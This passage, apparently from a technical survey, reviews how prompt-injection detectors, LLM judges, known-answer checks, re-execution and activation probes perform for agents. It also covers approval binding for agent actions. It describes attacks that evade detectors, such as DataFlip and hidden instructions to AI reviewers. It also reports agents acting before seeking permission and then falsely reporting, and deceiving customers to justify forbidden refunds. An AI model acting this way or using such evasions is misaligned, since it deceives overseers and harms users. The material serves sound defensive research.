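*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 detectors on the kind of text an agent receives. Four of them, Sheltron, Prismor, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs, came out in 2026. Liu used two simulated workplaces, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model, so the results were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted existing attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled every result that had changed as injected. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with inserted attacks.

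The detection rates in this table are for a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. The false alarm rates are for each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
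| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the 15 detectors on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, which explains much of the difference. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short, separate prompts. This did not help PIGuard detect the same attacks when the surrounding text was new. It detected 52.1% of the τ-bench results containing them and 55.8% of the results containing attacks that were not in its training data.

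False alarms can disrupt many tasks even when each one looks trivial. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless AgentDojo tool result that was just a notice that the password had been updated. At the default threshold, PIGuard's false alarms would have interrupted 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks.

Horizon-Labs had the best results on both simulated workplaces, and Liu found none of the test attacks in its training data. Wolf Defender's figures call for more caution, because its training data isn't public and its developers had evaluated it on attacks taken from AgentDojo. All the detection rates are probably higher than a company would see against a determined attacker, because the attacks were fixed and Liu used the same harmless texts to choose each threshold and to measure false alarms.

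A harder set of texts produced much worse results. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested 47,611 examples, about three quarters of them from BIPIA. Most of the harmless examples came from *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test that includes innocent text resembling an attack. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 detected 1.2% of attacks. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the attacks it missed at the default threshold had an average score of only 0.01.

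*PIDS-Bench* reports that when classifiers built to detect prompt injection wrongly flagged harmless text, about a third of the scores were above 0.9. Raising the threshold enough to clear those texts would also let many real attacks through.

Prompt Guard 2 seems to respond mainly to overt attempts to override a model's rules. In a small probe in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), it flagged all three overt examples but none of the 19 larger bundles of test material or the five shorter attack texts. It would probably give the Northgate note a low score too, since the note isn't addressed to a model and contains no request.

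### Long documents

Agents often ask reviewers to approve work based on long material, such as a large code change or an email thread. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The tasks were reviewing research papers, screening CVs, summarising emails and reviewing code, with 100 artificial documents for each. The planted text posed as a message from someone in authority, such as a senior engineer who wanted the code approved.

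Most detectors either flagged nearly everything or missed nearly everything.

| Detector | Emails: false alarms | Emails: attacks missed | Code: false alarms | Code: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 1% | 98% | 0% | 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 95% | 0% | 73% | 5% |
| Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
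| PIShield | 0% | 85% | 0% | 13% |

PIShield's result on code was the best balance in either column. PIShield examines a model's internal activity, so it is not a text classifier in the usual sense. On real business emails from the Enron archive, Prompt Guard 2 flagged every harmless thread.

These false alarm rates are hard to reconcile with the ones in the previous table, where Prompt Guard 2 hardly ever flagged harmless text. The difference may be partly because *Passing the Test You Trained On* used Meta's recommended windows, whereas *LongPIBench*'s main results come from screening each document whole. But when Liu and colleagues split the documents into segments, small segments reduced missed attacks and raised false alarms, and no detector achieved a good balance at any segment size. A developer would have to test the detector on the company's own documents, with the window size it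 will use in practice.

Length alone seems to weaken a defence that finds and removes planted text. In one experiment, researchers kept the attack the same and changed only the amount of harmless text around it. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when the model was given just a paper's abstract and 45% when it was given the full paper. This supports splitting up long material where possible, though splitting would make little difference to the Northgate invoice, which is only a page or two.

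### Messages that claim authority

The hardest text for a classifier is an ordinary business message with one false claim in it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built a test around such messages by generating 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The emails in each pair differed by a single clause, which either claimed that someone had already authorised the action, for example under a company policy, or made a neutral request. Neither version contained the stock phrases of a prompt injection.

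The researchers measured the result with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which describes how well a detector's scores separate two groups across all thresholds. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen email claiming authority scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

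The classifiers had little chance of doing well, because they were given only the email. A claim of authorisation is an attack only if it is false, which depends on what the user and the company have allowed. The test also doesn't show that the added clause made a strong attack. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, but also to 49.8% of the neutral ones. The result is best read as a warning against relying on a text classifier to check claims of authorisation.

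Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can avoid this problem. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. A filter that rejects every such claim blocks genuine refunds, and one that accepts them all lets an attacker through. The argument applies to a filter that cannot check the claim, so a company that can look up the approval is in a better position.

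In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the screening system in Aegis, his own open-source memory store for agents. It detected 83.2% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. But it accepted all 360 plain false statements he tried to plant, such as a wrong figure for how many playlists a user had. These were memory entries, not review requests, but they had the same form as the Northgate note. Karunanidhi concludes that a better text screen would not help, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information from outside the text.

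### Using a language model as a judge

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge the suspicious text. The developer describes what to look for in ordinary language, without needing thousands of labelled examples, and can give the model other information along with the text.

The simplest judges receive very little information. In PromptArmor, as *No More, No Less* (2026) describes it, a model reads each tool result and answers yes or no to whether it contains an instruction. Another model call removes any instruction it detects before the agent reads the text, but there is no further check if it misses one. The judge in *AgentWatcher* (2026) also receives the user's task and the agent's response. The judge in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) receives the user's request, the action the agent is about to take, the tool that supplied each argument and an excerpt from that tool's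 output.

The same sentence can be normal or suspicious depending on the user's task. If an email asks the reader to forward a form, an agent that was only asked to summarize the email has no reason to forward it, but forwarding it may be right if the user asked the agent to deal with the email. *AlignSentinel* (2026) tests this with harmless and malicious tool results for the same user request.

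It is less clear how much knowing the user's request helps in practice. Liu gave two small general-purpose models the request along with each tool result. At a 1% false alarm rate, they detected between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the simulated workplaces, which was worse than the best trained classifiers. Liu did not run the same models without the request, so we don't know how much it helped. Adding the request to Sheltron's input cut its detection rate on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%, though its developers don't document using it that way.

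The wording of the judge's instructions probably matters as well. One of Liu's judges caught 69% of one group of code attacks in BIPIA and 61% of another, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the agent answered the user's own question. It had been told to look for attempts to make the assistant do something, so it may not have counted a changed answer.

A stronger model makes a better judge. In tests by Lan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.757 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. But it detected only 8.4% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, and averaged 3.9 seconds per text, compared with 0.04 seconds for Prompt Guard 2.

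To save time, systems commonly let the classifier decide the easy cases and send only the uncertain ones to the judge. This works poorly if the classifier is confidently wrong. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the combined system had to send at least 91.9% of the texts to the judge. It still blocked over 40% of harmless texts, partly because the researchers had set the judge to be extremely cautious.

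The planted text can also manipulate the judge, since it enters the judge's context window too. Developers usually put markers around the outside text and tell the judge to treat it as data. *Compaction Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents that summarise their own long sessions, suggests that such instructions are only a partial defence. In its experiments, a rule against following planted instructions helped some models more than others, and even in the best case 62% of the attacks still passed into the summary. The study tested summarising rather than judging, but the weakness is similar.

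Developers can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools and accepting only a score or a yes-or-no answer from it. An attacker who steers the judge can then change its verdict but can't make it do anything else. If the judge also writes a reason that the reviewer sees, the planted text can reach the reviewer through that too.

A judge asked to look for instructions to an AI system should find none in the Northgate invoice, but one that is given the task and asked to look for changes to where money goes should flag the new account. Like a search of past payments, it would also flag honest changes of bank, which may be acceptable if the company wants a person to check every change of bank anyway.

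### Hidden instructions to AI peer reviewers

Some researchers have hidden text in their scientific papers telling AI peer reviewers to praise the work. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this attack in *Give a Positive Review Only*. They added instructions in tiny white text, which a person would not see, to 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They took the initial wording from real manuscripts, then had another model improve it in up to three rounds, using the reviewing model's feedback.

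The reviewing models scored each paper from 1 to 10. The improved text raised DeepSeek-Chat's average from 7.06 to 10.00 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 7.03 to 9.84. GPT-5's average rose less, from 5.73 to 6.99. These are 2025 models, so the effect sizes may differ for newer ones.

Zhou and colleagues then tried three versions of a defence with DeepSeek-Chat.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Average score | Papers scored over 1.5 points too high | Papers scored over 1.5 points too low |
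|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call detects and scores | 99% | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| A separate call detects, and software removes the text before scoring | 88% | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| The same, with the detector told that it is reviewing a paper | 97% | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |

The version with the highest detection rate gave the least reliable scores. Hidden text distorted the verdict even when it was detected, sometimes in the opposite direction from what the attacker wanted. An automated approver could have the same problem, which is a reason to separate the search for planted text from the decision about the action.

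The detection rates overstate how well the screening works. The first version's instructions listed phrases very close to those in the hidden text. All the figures come from papers that contained an attack, so they don't measure false alarms. When the researchers had a model write new hidden text to avoid detection, the first version caught only 24 of 100 attacks, and thirty papers scored more than 1.5 points above their normal rating.

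A fixed rule that flags any difference between the text extracted from a file and the text visible on the page might have done better, because it would work however the attacker had worded the hidden text. The attack works only if software extracts the text, since white text on white paper would not show up in an image of the page. The same rule would catch a hidden note in an invoice, but not the visible one from Northgate.

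### Why the finished request is harder to screen

All these tests screened material that an agent or model was about to read. Screening the review request instead is attractive because the request is one short text, while the sources may run to hundreds of pages, and because the reviewer will act on it.

An attack is probably much harder to find in text the agent has rewritten. Hidden characters and strange formatting usually disappear when a model puts something in its own words. A command such as "use this account" can turn into the claim that the supplier's account has changed. The claim may also lose its source, as when the invoice's statement about finance became "per finance". *Compaction Laundering* reports that one coding agent's summaries presented outside text as the user's own words 87% of the time when the text was disguised as a message from the user, compared with 6% for the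 same text without the disguise.

Liu found that classifiers work best on text that resembles their training examples, so one trained on emails and tool results may do badly on short requests written by an agent. Another difficulty is that legitimate requests often contain phrases like "per finance".

This is reasoning rather than a measured result. There appears to be no published benchmark that tests detectors on review requests written by agents. The closest work is on checking actions just before they happen, which is a different task from detecting a misleading explanation. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), for example, studies the review of a complete message or tool call.

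Some parts of a request deserve the same screening as a source. An agent may copy outside text word for word into a draft email, a file name or a code change, and any hidden characters can survive the copying. Software should run the rules that take little compute on these parts and also pass along any flag it raised on the source. If a classifier flags an invoice, the clerk reviewing the payment request should see that flag, whatever the agent has written about the invoice.

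The Northgate request is a single line of ordinary business English, and a judge that saw only that line would have no grounds for calling it an attack. The judge could instead list the claims that someone needs to verify, including "Account updated per finance", so that the clerk would know what to ask.

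## Tests that watch how the model behaves

A text classifier or judge has to recognise an attack from its wording, which the attacker can change. Other detectors look for how planted text affects a model. They can check whether the text disrupts a simple test task, run the agent again without the user's task, or read the model's internal activity just before it acts.

### Known-answer detection

In known-answer detection, software gives a model a task whose answer it already knows.

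1. Software generates a random string, called the key.
2. It tells a separate detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the text it wants to check.
3. It searches the model's output for the key.

If *g* is the detection model, *k* the key and *x* the text, the decision rule is:

> Flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(instruction to repeat *k*, followed by *x*).

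The rule assumes that a planted instruction competes with the instruction to repeat the key. The model's output should lack the key if the model follows the planted instruction, and contain it if the text is harmless. An attacker can't guess the key because software generates a new one each time.

The check requires one extra model call per text, with a very short output. A small model can do it, but a model that hasn't been trained for the check does it badly. Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, failed to return the key for at least 79% of harmless texts in every group tested, so it wrongly flagged them.

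DataSentinel (2025) improves the detection model by alternating between two training steps. One searches for planted text that gets past the detector, and the other adjusts the detector to catch it. Planted instructions easily distract the resulting model, but harmless text rarely does.

DataFlip, an attack published the same year, defeats this defence. Its designers knew the general wording of the instruction to the detector but not the key. They tested it with seven kinds of planted task, using 600 texts for each, and compared it with an older attack that ignores the detector. The table gives the range of results across the seven tasks.

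| Detection model | Harmless texts flagged | Older attack missed | DataFlip missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 79–100% | 0.8–8.5% | 4.5–11.7% |
| DataSentinel | 0–1% | 0% | 46.5–98.7% |

DataSentinel caught 53.5% of DataFlip texts when the planted task was summarisation, the task used in its training, and between 1.3% and 12.7% for the other six tasks. The paper's headline figures, a detection rate as low as 0% and an attack success rate of 91%, are the attack's best results. The untrained model looks better in the last column only because it flagged almost every text, harmless or not.

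The mistake is to assume that a model that returns the key has obeyed the developer. The attacker doesn't know the key, but it is in the context window beside the planted text, so a model following that text can still return it. In a separate test with 500 different keys, the detector returned the key while following the planted text 94.8% of the time.

The researchers express the chance of missing an attack as:

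> miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂ × *I*

Here ε₁ is the probability that the model follows the developer's instruction despite the planted text, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the planted text. *I* is 1 if following the planted text also produces the key, and 0 if it doesn't. For an ordinary attack *I* is 0, so only ε₁ matters. For an attack designed against the scheme *I* is 1, so ε₂ matters too. DataSentinel trains the model to follow planted instructions more readily, which lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. This is why it did so well on the older attack and so badly on DataFlip.

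The texts in the test contained only the attack, which gave the attacker one advantage. A real invoice would also contain ordinary content, which might weaken the attack. Hiding the detector's instructions would still not fix the scheme, because the test task would remain recognisably different from the agent's real one. More training against known attacks is also limited, because an attacker can reword the same attack in endless ways.

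A missing key is still worth acting on, because DataSentinel rarely lost the key on harmless text. A returned key is weak evidence of safety, so an approval screen shouldn't present it as a pass. The detection model would return the key for the Northgate invoice even if the outsider made no special effort to evade detection, because the note about the bank account gives the model no instruction to follow.

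### Running the agent again without the task

A detector called MELON tests the agent itself, using a method called masked re-execution. It runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's task replaced by a neutral instruction, such as a request to summarise. Both runs receive the same tool results. MELON treats any tool call that appears in both runs as coming from those results, because the second run didn't include the user's task.

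If *A*(*t*, *d*) is the set of tool calls the agent makes when given task *t* and data *d*, the rule is:

> Flag a call if it is in both *A*(user's task, *d*) and *A*(neutral task, *d*).

Software must record the calls in the masked run without carrying them out, or the test could cause the harm it is meant to detect. It must also allow for small differences when comparing calls, because a model may word an email slightly differently the second time or make the same call a step earlier.

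Suppose a company applied this to three versions of the Northgate invoice. If the method's assumption holds, the results should look like this.

| What the invoice contains | Calls with the clerk's task | Calls with the task hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to email the supplier list to an outsider | Pay the usual account, email the list | Email the list | Flags the email |
| A false note that the account has changed | Pay the new account | None | Flags nothing |
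| An ordinary request for payment | Pay the usual account | None | Flags nothing |

The method works well on the instruction to email the supplier list. The clerk never asked for an email, so the agent still tries to send it when the clerk's task is removed, but it no longer tries to make the legitimate payment.

The test fails on the false note because the clerk did ask for a payment. The fraudulent call combines the clerk's reason to pay with the outsider's account number. When software hides the clerk's task, the agent has no reason to pay anyone, so it doesn't make the fraudulent call, just as it wouldn't make an honest one.

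The masked run might make the payment anyway, since an invoice is itself a request for money. The method would then flag the fraudulent payment because it appears in both runs. But an agent that pays invoices without being asked would also pay honest ones, so the clerk would get a warning on every payment. Whether or not the masked run makes the payment, the method doesn't distinguish the changed account from the usual one.

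The comparison also covers only tool calls. If planted text makes the agent write "per finance" in its explanation, or leave an important email out of a summary, there may be no call to compare. An attacker who knows about the second run could also try to write text that affects the agent only when the user's real task is present. The test can also raise false alarms when the user properly asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. If a manager's email lists five things to do and the clerk asks the agent to do them, the agent may start on the list in both runs.

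Running the agent twice roughly doubles the number of model calls. A company could save money by doing the second run only when the agent is about to send a review request. A short delay matters less then, because a person has to read the request anyway. However, the company would have no check on the steps the agent takes without requesting review.

### Probes of internal activity

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, the layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, from which the model works out what comes next. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers:

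> score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The *h* values are the activations, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training. Researchers collect activations from two groups of examples, such as permitted and forbidden actions, and choose the weights that best separate the groups' scores. Software then flags any new case whose score passes a threshold. The method works only if activations differ consistently between the groups and a similar difference appears in new cases.

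The strongest evidence on using probes to supervise agents comes from Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram's *The Agent Knew* (2026). They built pairs of tasks in which a single fact decides whether an important action is allowed. In one task, the only access token the agent can find belongs to a colleague, who has marked it as personal. They ran four open-weight models, whose activations anyone can inspect, and trained a probe to recognise forbidden actions. The training examples included the same actions in versions of the tasks where they were allowed, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising the type of action.

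The probe reads the activations after the agent has finished reasoning but before it writes the tool call. Fayyazi and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of permitted important actions. On new tasks, the probe flagged between 84% and 98% of forbidden actions, depending on the model, and between 7% and 14% of permitted ones. Its AUROC was 0.94. At this point in the agent's process, a language model that read the agent's written reasoning was just as accurate.

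The probe was much faster, though. It needs no extra model call if software can capture the activations while the agent runs, and the weighted sum takes less than 20 millionths of a second. The experiments used an additional pass through the model, which brought the time to between 32 and 97 milliseconds. The language model that read the reasoning took about 33 seconds per action.

Only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe. A company that runs an open-weight model can build one itself, but a company that pays to use a closed model usually depends on the provider to build it.

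### When the agent takes planted text for the user's request

Fayyazi and colleagues also tested the same probe on prompt injection, using AgentDojo, one of the simulated workplaces from the classifier tests. AgentDojo's standard attack puts an instruction in a tool result and signs it with the user's name. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless actions, the probe flagged 7% of the calls gpt-oss made for the attacker and 9% of those Gemma-4 made, slightly fewer than if it had flagged 10% of all actions at random.

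The probe failed because the agents took the planted text for the user's instruction. gpt-oss mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of injected calls. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the probe tracks whether the agent treats an action as authorised, not whether it really is. Among calls to the same tool, injected calls tended to score lower than harmless ones, as if they were more clearly authorised, although the difference was not statistically significant for Gemma-4.

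Telling the agents not to obey instructions in tool results did not solve the problem. The 9% figure for Gemma-4 comes from a run with that warning, and the warning had little effect on gpt-oss.

A probe trained directly on injections did much better. Fayyazi and colleagues kept the same method but fitted new weights to tool calls from 29 AgentDojo tasks. They counted a call as positive only if the agent was following the planted instruction, so calls by an agent that had seen an injection and ignored it counted as negative.

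| What the probe learned from | Injected calls flagged, gpt-oss | Injected calls flagged, Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions, no injections | 7% | 9% |
| Injected calls in AgentDojo | 89% | 88% |

All four figures are for a 10% false alarm rate on harmless calls. The researchers tested the second probe on tasks they had left out when fitting it. It also worked when they left out whole categories of attacker's goal, so it was not just matching goals it had been fitted on. But every attack used the same standard form, with the instruction signed in the user's name, so the result is little evidence about injections in a different style.

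Detecting an attack did not always prevent it. When the new probe flagged a call, software adjusted the model's activations and made it write that step again. On 68 further tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss, with no measurable loss on ordinary work. Some attacks still succeeded partly because the adjustment changed only about three quarters of the flagged actions. Stopping the flagged action and asking a person would avoid this problem, if the person could tell what was wrong with the action.

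A probe can also examine the incoming text before the agent decides on anything. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear classifier on the activations a model produces when it reads a prompt with or without an injected instruction. The model doesn't have to write a response, which keeps the computation down. The classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on the type of text. For example, in the *LongPIBench* tests, PIShield missed far more attacks in emails than in code.

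A detector that examines the text, such as PIShield, can warn about an attack that the agent goes on to ignore, which is useful if a company wants to know that a supplier's invoice contains planted instructions. The probe trained on AgentDojo is meant to warn only if the agent complies with the attack, which should mean fewer interruptions for the reviewer.

There is no good evidence that either kind of probe works against an attacker who is trying to evade it. Fayyazi and colleagues did not test theirs against an adaptive attack, and they cite research in which optimised attacks defeated detectors that read activations. DataSentinel also looked nearly perfect until someone designed an attack for it, so a figure such as 88% should be treated as provisional.

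### Requests for permission that arrive too late

In the same experiments, some review requests were misleading without an outside attacker. Some agents carried out a forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet done it. When the approver refused, the agent reported that it could not complete the action, even though it already had. Fayyazi and colleagues call this "retroactive permission laundering".

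Three models took 1,081 forbidden actions in total. When the agent asked for permission after the action, its final report was false 70% of the time, compared with 8% when it did not ask. Muse, which gave the most false reports, gave them about 70% of the time whether or not it had asked. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss rarely asked late, but when they did, it was a strong sign that the report would be false.

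In published records of a customer-service test, four older commercial models misled people before making 60 of the 227 changes that broke the rules. Each time, the model made a false statement that seemed to justify the change. The models made no such statements before the 667 changes that followed the rules. In one case, the agent told a customer that a three-day-old booking had been made within the last 24 hours. The customer confirmed the cancellation, and the agent issued a full refund that the airline's policy didn't allow.

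A late request is easier to catch than a false justification, because software can check whether the action has already run. Software can also hold a suspicious action and request permission itself, rather than relying on the agent to ask. Fayyazi and colleagues tested this arrangement with their original probe. The first time the probe flagged an action, the software adjusted the agent and had it try again. After that, the software sent each flagged action to a simulated approver. For Gemma-4, the share of test runs with a forbidden action fell from 70% to 9%, and the model completed no less of the permitted work. For gpt-oss, the share fell only from 78% to 60%.

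### Two invoices with the same words

Better training can't make any of these tests reliable on the Northgate payment. Two invoices could have the same text, including the note about the new bank account, when one comes from Northgate, which really has changed banks, and the other from a fraudster. The agent's task and everything else in its context window could also be the same.

Activations depend only on the model and the text it has read, so a probe must give both invoices the same score. A second run of the agent, or a request to repeat a key, has the same chance of producing any given output for both. Fayyazi and colleagues prove this in general form. If *M* is any detector that sees only the agent's context, and that context is equally likely to arise in the permitted and the forbidden case, then:

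> P(*M* flags the forbidden case) = P(*M* flags the permitted case)

The detection rate then equals the false alarm rate, which is no better than guessing. In the experiments, detectors performed at chance until the agent had read the fact that made the action forbidden. The proof does not apply if the fraudster's invoice differs in some way the detector can see, such as an odd sender address, but a careful fraudster will leave few such differences.

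The missing fact has to come from somewhere the outsider doesn't control. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent built on this principle. One model plans and acts but sees only the trusted parts of the screen, while a second model reads the rest and has no tools. A value can pass from the second model to the first only if it matches an expectation that software derived from trusted sources, using a component that never saw the value. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a value of their choosing through it.

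Checking only the form of the value would not be enough, because a planted value can have the same type as the correct one, as a fraudster's account number does. Seip and colleagues tested attacks of this kind, and none succeeded against their agent. The agent completed 86.2% of the tasks on one benchmark, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design that keeps the planning model from seeing the screen at all. These results assume that the user has listed the trusted websites and contacts in advance and that nobody has broken into them.

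For the Northgate payment, the trusted source would be the company's own supplier file. The fraudster's account number would not match the one on file, but neither would Northgate's new number if it had really changed banks. Someone would still have to call the supplier, using a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

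## Comparing the agent's explanation with the recorded action

Reviewers can't investigate every request in full, so it makes sense to let software check what it can first. Whether a request describes the action that the system will execute has a definite answer. If the agent asks to archive old drafts but the recorded action deletes them, the two disagree, whatever the cause, and nobody has to judge whether the wording looks like an attack.

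A company could compare the agent's explanation with the recorded action and warn the reviewer when they differ. A safer approach is to build the reviewer's screen from the recorded action (trusted rendering) and prevent anyone from using the approval for a different action (binding). Both ideas come from digital signatures and online payments.

### What you see is what you sign

When someone signs a contract digitally, they read it on a screen, but their computer signs a file. A faulty or malicious program could display one contract and sign another. The two should match, a requirement that Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen named "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) in 1998.

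"What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is impossible if taken literally. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that a signer never sees the bits of the file, only one possible representation of them. Josang and Alfayyadh explain in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature's security also depends on the integrity of the computer that runs the signing program. An approval screen has the same two weak points. The code that turns a tool call into readable text can leave something out, and the screen may be on a computer that the agent can alter.

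European payment law applies the idea to online payments under the name "dynamic linking". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers payments that need strong authentication, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. It sets these requirements for the bank or other payment provider:

- It must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
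- It must issue an authentication code that is specific to that amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate the code.
- It may accept the code only once.
- It must protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage.

Batches are harder because a company may send hundreds of payments at once. The European Banking Authority addressed this in *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a published answer to a question about the rule. It said that the code must be linked to every payee in the batch, and that the payer should be able to check the list if they wish. The same principle would suit an agent that asks to pay all the week's invoices together. The fraudster's account would then be on the list, but the clerk would have to open the list to find it.

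The regulation is a useful precedent, but it may not apply to the Northgate payment because it lets providers skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems that the authorities consider at least as secure. The law behind it is also changing. *The new EU payments rulebook*, a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a replacement package that negotiators agreed on in November 2025 but that had not yet been formally adopted when the guide was written.

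### From the tool call to the payment

A payment rule can concentrate on the amount and the payee, but a harmful change to an email could be in the recipients, subject, body or attachments. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in the preprint *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe a system that links the approval to every argument of a tool call. They present their attacks and measurements as the new contribution and don't claim to have invented the method, which Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and other designs already use in part.

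The system is called ASU (Agent Step-Up). It is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent's important actions must pass through. With the Northgate invoice, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the payment call to the gateway, along with its explanation. The gateway captures the call and holds it.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, so that it always writes the same action in the same way. For example, it writes file paths in full and email addresses in lower case. If the call contains an argument that the tool's definition doesn't list, the gateway refuses it.
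3. The gateway computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the standard form.
4. The gateway builds a screen from the standard form and sends it to the clerk's phone without passing it through the agent.
5. The gateway puts the agent's explanation in a separate box, closed by default, with a label saying that the text is untrusted.
6. If the clerk approves, the phone signs a message containing the digest. The gateway checks the signature and executes the call it stored in step 1. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

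The second and third steps can be written as:

> Δ = Canon(tool, arguments, context)
>
> *h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

Canon produces the standard form, Δ. The context includes the user, the session and the time. JCS (the JSON Canonicalization Scheme) fixes the order and format of the fields, so the same content always produces the same bytes. SHA-256 turns those bytes into a 256-bit number, *h*. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different *h*, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same *h*. The agent's explanation is not part of Δ, so rewording it doesn't change what the clerk signs.

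The signed message also contains an identifier for this request and a random number that the gateway uses only once. Without them, someone could reuse an old approval to make the company pay twice.

Running only the stored call prevents ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. *Bank-World* (2026) tests agents on banking tasks in which they must get approval for a particular action and amount before acting. The agents broke this rule in 41 attempts. In one, a Gemini model transferred $51,800 when the approved amount was $43,650, although it had information showing that its revised request was still pending. A gateway that ran only the stored, approved call would have transferred either $43,650 or nothing.

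An "always allow" button needs similar treatment because it approves future actions. In ASU, the gateway writes the standing permission itself, based on the action the reviewer just approved. The permission can let the amount vary up to a limit, but never the recipient, account, web address or file path. It also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

### Rules for the screen

Trusted code can still produce a misleading screen. For example, if it shows only the first of two recipients, the reviewer misses the second even though everything on the screen is true. Kodathala and colleagues therefore require that different actions always produce different screens, and they set rules for how to display each value.

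| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Put each value in quotation marks and state its type | Different values can look identical |
| List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title | A reviewer may check the first and miss the rest |
| Mark any recipient or account that is new | A familiar name can hide an unfamiliar destination |
| Show hidden characters as visible marks, and long blank stretches as a count | The reviewer can't judge text they can't see |
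| Shorten long values only with a warning and a button that shows the rest | The important part may be at the end |
| Keep names chosen by the agent apart from the screen's own labels | The agent's wording can pass for the system's |
| Flag any command that contains a program written out in full | A short command can do many things |

Following these rules, the clerk's screen for the Northgate payment might look like this:

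| Part of the screen | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Title | PAY "Northgate Supplies", account "20774103" |
| Warning | First payment to this account |
| Amount | "18400.00" [type: amount], "USD" [type: currency] |
| Agent's explanation | A closed box marked "Untrusted: written by the agent, may be false" |

The clerk now learns that the account is new, even if the agent left that out. But the payee's name on this screen is another argument the model filled in, so it doesn't show who owns the account.

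An approval screen should always show the value that decides where the money goes. Kodathala and colleagues found that the sample screen for Google's Agent Payments Protocol leaves it out. The protocol ties the payment to the payee's identifier, but the screen shows a name that the merchant chose, so two different payees can look the same. The protocol's own checks on amounts and payees withstood the researchers' attacks.

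### What agent software does by default

Developers who add an approval step with a standard toolkit often get much weaker protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits for building or running agents. They could test whether the action executed was the one approved for eight approval features. Three executed exactly what the reviewer had approved, one did so only partly, and four allowed someone to change the action after approval. None of the toolkits produced a signed record that an outsider could check, and most left the design of the reviewer's screen to the developer. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, and any of the results could change with the next release.

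A developer can fix much of this without waiting for the toolkit to change, by storing the exact call when the agent requests approval and running only that copy. The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't write to. In most of the toolkits, the approval code runs inside the agent's process, so an agent that an attacker controls could reach that code.

### Tests with simulated approvers

No human subjects took part in the ASU experiments. Some approvers were simple programs that followed fixed rules, and the others were language models.

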